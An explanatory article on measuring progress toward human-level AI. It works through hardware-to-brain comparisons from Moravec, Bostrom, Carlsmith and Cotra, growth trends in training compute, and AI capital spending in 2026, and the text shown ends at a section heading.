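# Measuring Progress Toward Human-Level AI: Hardware, Resources, Algorithms and the Choice of a Metric

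## What is being measured, and why the choice of measure matters

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. No single measure captures progress toward it, so researchers follow quantities they expect to rise as AI gets closer, such as the speed of computer chips, the money companies spend on them, the rate at which better methods appear, test scores, and the share of human tasks that machines can handle. These quantities do not rise together, so people who watch different ones can disagree about whether AI progress sped up last year, and they disagree far more about how much is left to do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework for measuring this progress exists (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a near-synonym for human-level AI).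 They say the lack of one leads to subjective claims about AI and makes it harder to govern.

Progress toward human-level AI is hard to measure partly because the term is loosely defined. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and then lists what that leaves open. A system that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year will put nobody out of a job, so it hardly counts as human-level for questions about wages, though it may count for questions about what a dangerous AI could do. Skills also develop unevenly. If a machine must match people at every skill to count as human-level, it will be far better than people at many of them by the time it does, and some of the consequences people expect from human-level AI may arrive before then. Researchers have proposed several stricter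 and looser definitions, and how far away human-level AI appears depends on which one is used.

An indicator is a quantity that people track over time as a sign of something else, as economists track unemployment to judge the health of an economy. A combined index is one number made by adding or multiplying several indicators, each with a weight. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who rank countries on things like competitiveness, describes a long-running dispute over such indexes. Supporters find one number easier to grasp than many separate indicators, while critics prefer to leave the indicators separate, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

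### The chain from money to effects

Most indicators of AI progress measure some stage of the same process. A developer spends money on chips. The chips do arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. A training algorithm uses these operations to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, producing a model that can perform tasks. People then use the model, which affects jobs, research and economic output.

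Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by the research group Epoch AI, calculates it for Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for AI training. The chip cost about $30,000 and did about 10^15 FLOP/s. A year has some 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip could do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or roughly 10^18 for each dollar of its price. This figure holds for small orders, but each operation costs more when thousands of chips work together, because they also need cooling, power and fast connections.

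The total FLOP that a developer uses to train one model is its training compute. How far that compute goes depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency doubles, the compute needed halves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the two conversions as functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ stands for price-performance. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts the budget into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Put together,

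*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time, so a fixed budget buys better performance each year, and a fixed performance costs less.

Pilz and his co-authors report that training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of at least 200. They also report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, the chips would reduce the cost by a factor of 4 and the methods by a factor of about 40. Together they would reduce it by a factor of about 160, which is roughly consistent with the reported fall. Researchers often do the same multiplication for whole models, where they multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year to get effective compute.

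Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a numerical measure such as a model's error in predicting the next word of a text, from capability, the real-world problems a model can solve, such as writing a working program. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but a capability may appear abruptly, and nobody has a formula that reliably predicts capability from performance.

The chain also contains a feedback loop. In *GATE*, more effective compute lets AI take over more kinds of work, which raises economic output, and part of that output goes into more chips and research. AI companies' revenue, for example, is therefore both a result of earlier progress and a source of money for further progress. Some inputs are missing from the chain. Epoch AI's modellers acknowledge that they leave out the supply and quality of training data, and Pilz and his co-authors assume there is enough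 of it.

An indicator's strengths depend largely on where it sits on the chain. Dollars and FLOP are relatively easy to count, but they are only means to an end. People care about the effects at the other end of the chain, which are slow to appear and hard to attribute to AI.

### Speed and distance

Most statistics on AI give a rate of growth, which is not enough to predict when AI will reach human level. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. To predict a date from this rate, we would also need to know how much compute human-level AI requires, and the growth rate does not tell us that.

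Other claims describe how far AI has come toward human-level abilities. *AI Progress Estimate*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog that predates today's language models, offers the guess that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The guess is long out of date as a forecast, but it shows that such a claim needs a starting point, an end point and some idea of what a tenth of the way would look like. Burnell and colleagues propose instead to measure each mental ability separately. They would test AI systems and a large sample of adults on the same tasks and record what percentage of the people each system outperforms.

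A steady growth rate can be stated as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude per year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth of *g* orders of magnitude a year multiplies a quantity by 10^*g* each year and doubles it every 0.301/*g* years, since 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2. The fivefold yearly growth of training compute therefore equals 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which equals 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

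Orders of magnitude are convenient because factors that multiply become numbers that add. Training compute is money spent times operations per dollar, so its growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of theirs. The cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and cheaper computation adds 0.17. The total of 0.71 is almost exactly the measured growth in training compute, though the match is a little lucky because the figures cover different periods.

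### Kinds of scale

Whether such sums make sense depends on the type of scale. Restaurant ratings form an ordinal scale. Four stars are better than three, but the step from three to four need not equal the step from four to five. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Weight has a true zero, so it forms a ratio scale. A 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one, whether the weights are given in kilograms or pounds.

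*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies AI measurements by type of scale. A model's leaderboard rank is ordinal. Training time and energy use are on ratio scales, and dollars and FLOP belong with them. Perrier places capability scores from item response theory on an interval scale, which falls between the other two. Item response theory is a statistical method that infers test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of results.

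Orders of magnitude are meaningful for quantities with a true zero, such as spending and compute, but not for a score whose zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI therefore reports the growth of its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted to results on many tests, as 14 points a year rather than as a multiple.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Percentage scores on benchmarks can mislead as a measure of progress because the same gain in capability can raise them by very different amounts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats the score as depending on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. On a standard curve of this kind, a one-unit gain in capability raises the score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of middling difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. Someone who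 watched only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

Choosing a unit is partly a matter of agreement, in AI as in other fields. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the metre began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator, and that James Watt's horsepower let people compare quite different machines. They see no reason in principle why mental abilities could not get units in the same way. However, agreement on a unit does not guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability, which has to be shown with evidence.

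### A worked example

Sound indicators can point in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also reports that the best capability scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Any overall judgment of progress in this period depends on how much weight each series is given.

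A hypothetical case with three indicators shows the difficulty precisely. All three are on ratio scales, so their growth in orders of magnitude can be averaged.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in price-performance | 0.15 (1.41×) | 0.10 (1.26×) |
| Growth in spending | 0.40 (2.51×) | 0.30 (2.00×) |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 0.30 (2.00×) | 0.50 (3.16×) |
| Index with equal weights | 0.283 | 0.300 |
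| Index with weights 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.300 |

With equal weights, year 1 scores (0.15 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3 = 0.283 and year 2 scores (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50)/3 = 0.300, so year 2 was faster. If spending counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, year 1 scores 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.3125 and year 2 scores 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.300, so year 1 was faster. The ranking changes even though the measurements are the same.

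Counting in doublings would also leave both verdicts unchanged, because it would multiply every entry by the same factor, 3.32. The verdict depends on the weights because year 1 was ahead by 0.05 in price-performance and 0.10 in spending, but behind by 0.20 in algorithms. If hardware and algorithms have equal weights, year 1 comes out ahead only when spending's weight exceeds three-sevenths, about 43%. If algorithms get more than a third of the total weight, year 1 cannot come out ahead, however the rest is divided.

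The invented growth rates of 0.30 and 0.50 orders of magnitude a year fall within the range of published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on large language models, collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or 0.45 to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. *GATE* cites slower estimates, with a halving every 9 to 16 months, or 0.23 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. Uncertainty about a real year could therefore be as large as the difference between the two imaginary years.

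Even choosing equal weights is a judgment that a tenfold rise in spending counts exactly as much as a tenfold gain in efficiency. Statisticians have several methods for choosing weights, but each requires some prior idea of what drives progress or what counts as progress. One such idea is that hardware sets the pace. *GATE* attributes to Moravec, Good and Kurzweil the expectation that large breakthroughs would follow once raw computing power neared certain thresholds. Others would track total resources, including money and training compute as well as chips, because in Epoch AI's words "the story is dominated by scale". *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that a short list of research problems, including continual learning and reliability, stands between present systems and the goal, so the measure should be new ideas. People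 who build capability indexes prefer to measure what models can do, whatever combination of chips, money and ideas produced it. Since the goal is human-level AI, Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with people directly, one mental ability at a time.

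## Hardware: comparing computers with the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to believe that hardware determines how fast AI progresses while he was trying to make computers see. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

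Moravec (1998) takes his main evidence in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* from the history of the field. He reports that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Computers became cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, and researchers went from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations. AI made little progress in those thirty years. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles along roads. Chess was the exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout, and chess programs went from atrocious play in 1958 to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

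Methods also improved in the 1990s, so this history does not show how much of the progress came from hardware. But Moravec attributes the better methods partly to faster machines. At 1 MIPS the best programs were hand-crafted, while at 100 MIPS programs could have so many adjustable settings that learning tuned them better than a programmer could. Later developments fit this account. Epoch AI observes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute.

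### Estimating the brain's computing power

To say when computers will match the brain, Moravec first needed the brain's speed in the same units. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is simple and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

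10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes it worth 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scales by volume, but he also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. He offers chess as a check. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a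 thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Since nobody has measured that fraction, a brain estimate ten times higher or lower would have passed the check about as easily.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds an upper estimate that counts signals between neurons. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. This is 1,000 times Moravec's figure because it allows for a simulation of every neuron, while Moravec's requires very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made a similar case in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, put the brain at about 10^16.

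The most thorough review of such estimates came in 2020 from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, much as Bostrom did.
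- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did.
- The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain can move around.

Carlsmith relies mostly on the first method and finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is within the plausible range, and the difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith gives the retina method less weight because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computation would fully replicate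 the retina. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures than Moravec's.

All of these figures are guesses at how much computation would be enough with the right software, and the minimum needed could be much lower. Carlsmith also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real machines more than arithmetic does.

### From a brain estimate to a date

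The second step is to extrapolate the price of computation, and the third is to find the year when the trend line crosses the brain estimate. That year depends on the price of the machine being considered. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain. But he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so the date that matters is when a brain's worth of computing costs about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Based on these trends, he expected the crossing in the 2020s.

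Bostrom applied the argument to the fastest supercomputer, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second at the end of 1997. If the top speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, it would pass Moravec's estimate between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's own upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

Moravec had used the method before, with poor results. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put computers a factor of one million behind the brain and concluded that electronics could close the gap in ten years. He also revised his later dates. In 2009, when cost reductions seemed to have slowed, he expected closing the gap to take another 20 or 30 years (Grace 2015).

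More recent growth has been slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, has risen by 36% a year. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown faster, by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

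These figures are enough to repeat Moravec's calculation. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so $1,000 bought 8.8 × 10^13. If the brain does *B* FLOP/s and price-performance keeps growing by 0.173 orders of magnitude a year, the number of years from the end of 2025 until $1,000 buys a match is

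*t* = log₁₀(*B* / 8.8 × 10^13) / 0.173.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost of matching chips, end of 2025 | Year when $1,000 buys a match | Same, with growth of 66% or 36% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | $110 | 2020 | 2021 or 2018 |
| 10^15 (middle) | $11,000 | 2032 | 2030 or 2033 |
| 10^17 (high) | $1.1 million | 2043 | 2039 or 2048 |

The 2020 date comes from extending the trend back to before the data begin, though $1,000 certainly bought more than 10^13 FLOP/s by early 2023. Each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by almost six years, so Carlsmith's range spreads it over 23 years. The uncertainty in the growth rate moves the middle date by only about three years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the brain, and better measurements of chips would do little to narrow the forecast.

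The comparison depends as much on the choice of machine as on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. A single H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches the middle estimate, is 100 times the low estimate of 10^13, and is one hundredth of the high estimate of 10^17. If chip speed keeps growing at 36% a year, a single chip will take another 15 years to reach the high estimate.

By the same arithmetic, $1,000 of chips would have reached Moravec's own figure, 10^14, in the spring of 2026. His 1998 hardware forecast was remarkably good. The comparison makes it look somewhat better than it was, because it uses the chips' peak speed, leaves out the rest of the computer and assumes $1,000 can buy a fraction of a much more expensive chip. Moravec could also be right about the hardware without knowing when human-level AI would arrive.

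### Software and training

A computer as fast as the brain still needs the right program, and creating that program may be very hard. Carlsmith calls this a basic objection to forecasts from hardware alone, and notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised it. Moravec replied, "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's paper, Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or the largest one available to any researcher. If it is the median, he pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The choice greatly affects the predicted date of human-level AI, because in 1998 the top supercomputers were several thousand times faster than the machines behind most AI programs, a gap of about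 twelve doublings.

Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. He made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 researchers would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, would work for large networks. But developers train today's largest models with backpropagation, and the method owes little to new discoveries about the brain. This supports the hardware view, since an old algorithm did far more on faster machines. It also counts against the idea that researchers must first understand how the brain learns.

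A more specific objection is that the brain estimates give the speed needed to run a human-level system, but a developer must first train it, which takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Training also produces software that developers do not know how to write by hand, so an estimate of training compute covers at least part of the software problem.

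### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this idea. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target is defined by effects, so it could arrive before or after AI that does everything people do. Her main formula is

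training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*F* is the computation the model performs in a subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centres it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she judged the AI designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She centres it on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of connections in the brain. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, where *K* and α come from studies of how much more data larger networks need. *H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

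Cotra calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer-service calls might get useful feedback within seconds, while one that needs abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might get it only after years. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about as many examples as parameters, the formula gives 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP, which is her median for short horizons.

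She combined three versions of this calculation with three other comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight according to how likely she thought it was to be right. Epoch AI's summary of her work gives these figures:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
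| Short horizon | Feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with years per example | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
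| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure includes a large upward adjustment. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs only about 10^24 FLOP by that age. Cotra raised the requirement partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because somebody would probably have built such a system already if so little computation were enough.

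To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's output, and that methods would keep improving. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she estimated about an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

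The weights are judgments, and no experiment supports the 30% for medium horizons. Their effect on the forecast is limited because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports that a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date as the weighted anchors combined. It attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her growth rates. Her model and a successor projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while more recent data put the growth at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. The medians for short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes nine years to close at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. Faster growth therefore brings the date closer and makes the choice of anchor less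 important.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce the rest, and that such AI might need only short-horizon training. In March 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI research had roughly a 10% chance of being fully automated by the end of that year. In 2020 she had given transformative AI, a broader milestone, only about an 8% chance by 2030.

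### After computers passed the estimates

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom noted that year that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in late 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, an amount Carlsmith thought the task was unlikely to need.

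These crossings rule out the simplest version of the hardware view, in which human-level AI appears as soon as some computer is fast enough, unless every estimate is far too low. Neither Moravec nor Bostrom held that version. Moravec expected supercomputers to go to physicists while AI waited for cheap machines, and Bostrom allowed for a delay before AI researchers got access to such computers. Cheap hardware did reach the middle of the range of estimates at about the time AI began to improve quickly. The hardware view predicts this, but spending on AI rose and methods improved in the same years, so the timing alone cannot show which of the three was responsible.

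Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than twice the computation a brain performs by age 32 under the middle estimate. PaLM was well short of human-level, so either the training methods of 2022 used computation less efficiently than a growing child does, or the middle estimate is too low. Either way, Cotra was right to adjust the lifetime anchor upward.

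The comparison with the brain is quite different for running a model than for training one. An August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence compares a ten-year-old's brain, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, with a leading model that uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a short piece of text). At 100 tokens a second, the model would use 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 4% of the child's figure. Yet Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, close to a ten-year-old's pace, and several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Cotra judged that AI agents were still clearly unable to organise a typical wedding by themselves.

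No single crossing date can describe abilities this uneven. Moravec expected some of this. He compared the growth of computing power to a flood that covers the lowlands of arithmetic first, then the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and last the peaks of movement and social interaction. The order has held up fairly well, but his estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date only for the last abilities computers would reach.

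Price-performance also leaves out how much hardware people buy, and larger budgets account for most of the recent growth in training compute.

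## Resources: money, training computation and researchers

Some researchers track AI progress by the resources that developers put into it. In *AI and Compute*, an analysis for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) name better algorithms, more data and more computation as three drivers of progress. They chose to track computation because it is far easier to count than the other two and because, at least in many areas of AI, more of it fairly predictably improves performance.

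Resources also change before results do. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so construction sites show how much computation developers will have well before anyone trains a model there. Epoch AI (2026) tracks the sites through satellite images and permits, and describes them as an early signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. Resources are also harder to fake than test scores. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions that resemble the test, but it can hardly hide or invent a data centre that draws as much power as a city, and publicly traded companies must report their capital spending to investors.

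### Estimating a model's training compute

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, researchers usually estimate it with the formula

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time.

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Amodei and Hernandez apply the formula to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of deep learning (AI based on neural networks with many layers). Its creators trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each. Assuming 33% utilisation and 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the total is

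2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

They check the result by counting the operations directly. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images, each used 90 times. Classifying an image takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, and training on it takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. The total is 1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3, or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

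The two methods do not always agree this well, and Amodei and Hernandez aim only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error that large could reverse a comparison between two models from the same year, but it barely affects a long trend. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or a billion times AlexNet's total. At 33% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips would take almost six months to complete that run.

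### How fast training compute has grown

Amodei and Hernandez compared 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and was doubling every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled about every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip does under Moore's law, it would have risen only sevenfold over the same period. Chips designed for AI explained part of the difference, but most of it came from developers who used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on that trend.

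The 3.4-month doubling did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The paper's own data on 123 notable systems show slower growth and a separate group of very large models starting in late 2015.

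| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Amodei and Hernandez | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

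The two studies disagree mainly because they include different systems and group them differently. Amodei and Hernandez drew one line through a small sample that began with ordinary models and ended with giant ones, which made the line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, though they are not confident that the groups are distinct. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have an especially large effect on the estimates. Epoch AI leaves both out of its later estimates because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

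Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute has a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Training Grok 4 took about 3,000 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero had less than eight years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the ratio would have been more than 100 million.

Rising costs made the slowdown predictable. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a single experiment would cost $200 billion within five or six years. That was 1% of US GDP, about the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project.

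Epoch AI also divides the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.6, slightly below the 4.2-fold growth measured directly, because some models lack one of the three figures.

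Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs had not lengthened, training compute would have grown about 2.7-fold a year since 2018. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, which would make training compute depend even more on money.

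### Capital spending in 2026

Four companies pay for much of the world's AI hardware. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, they expected in October to make these capital investments in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

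The four companies together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the year's total for five companies at up to $828 billion. The four have also committed to spending much more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending on data centres, leases and energy by these companies and the software company Oracle.

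These totals are a poor measure of how much computation goes into the most advanced models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems. Most of the chips already in operation are used for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and the programs that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

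The developers' own budgets are a closer guide. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic paid close to $10 billion for computation and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Research compute and research staff

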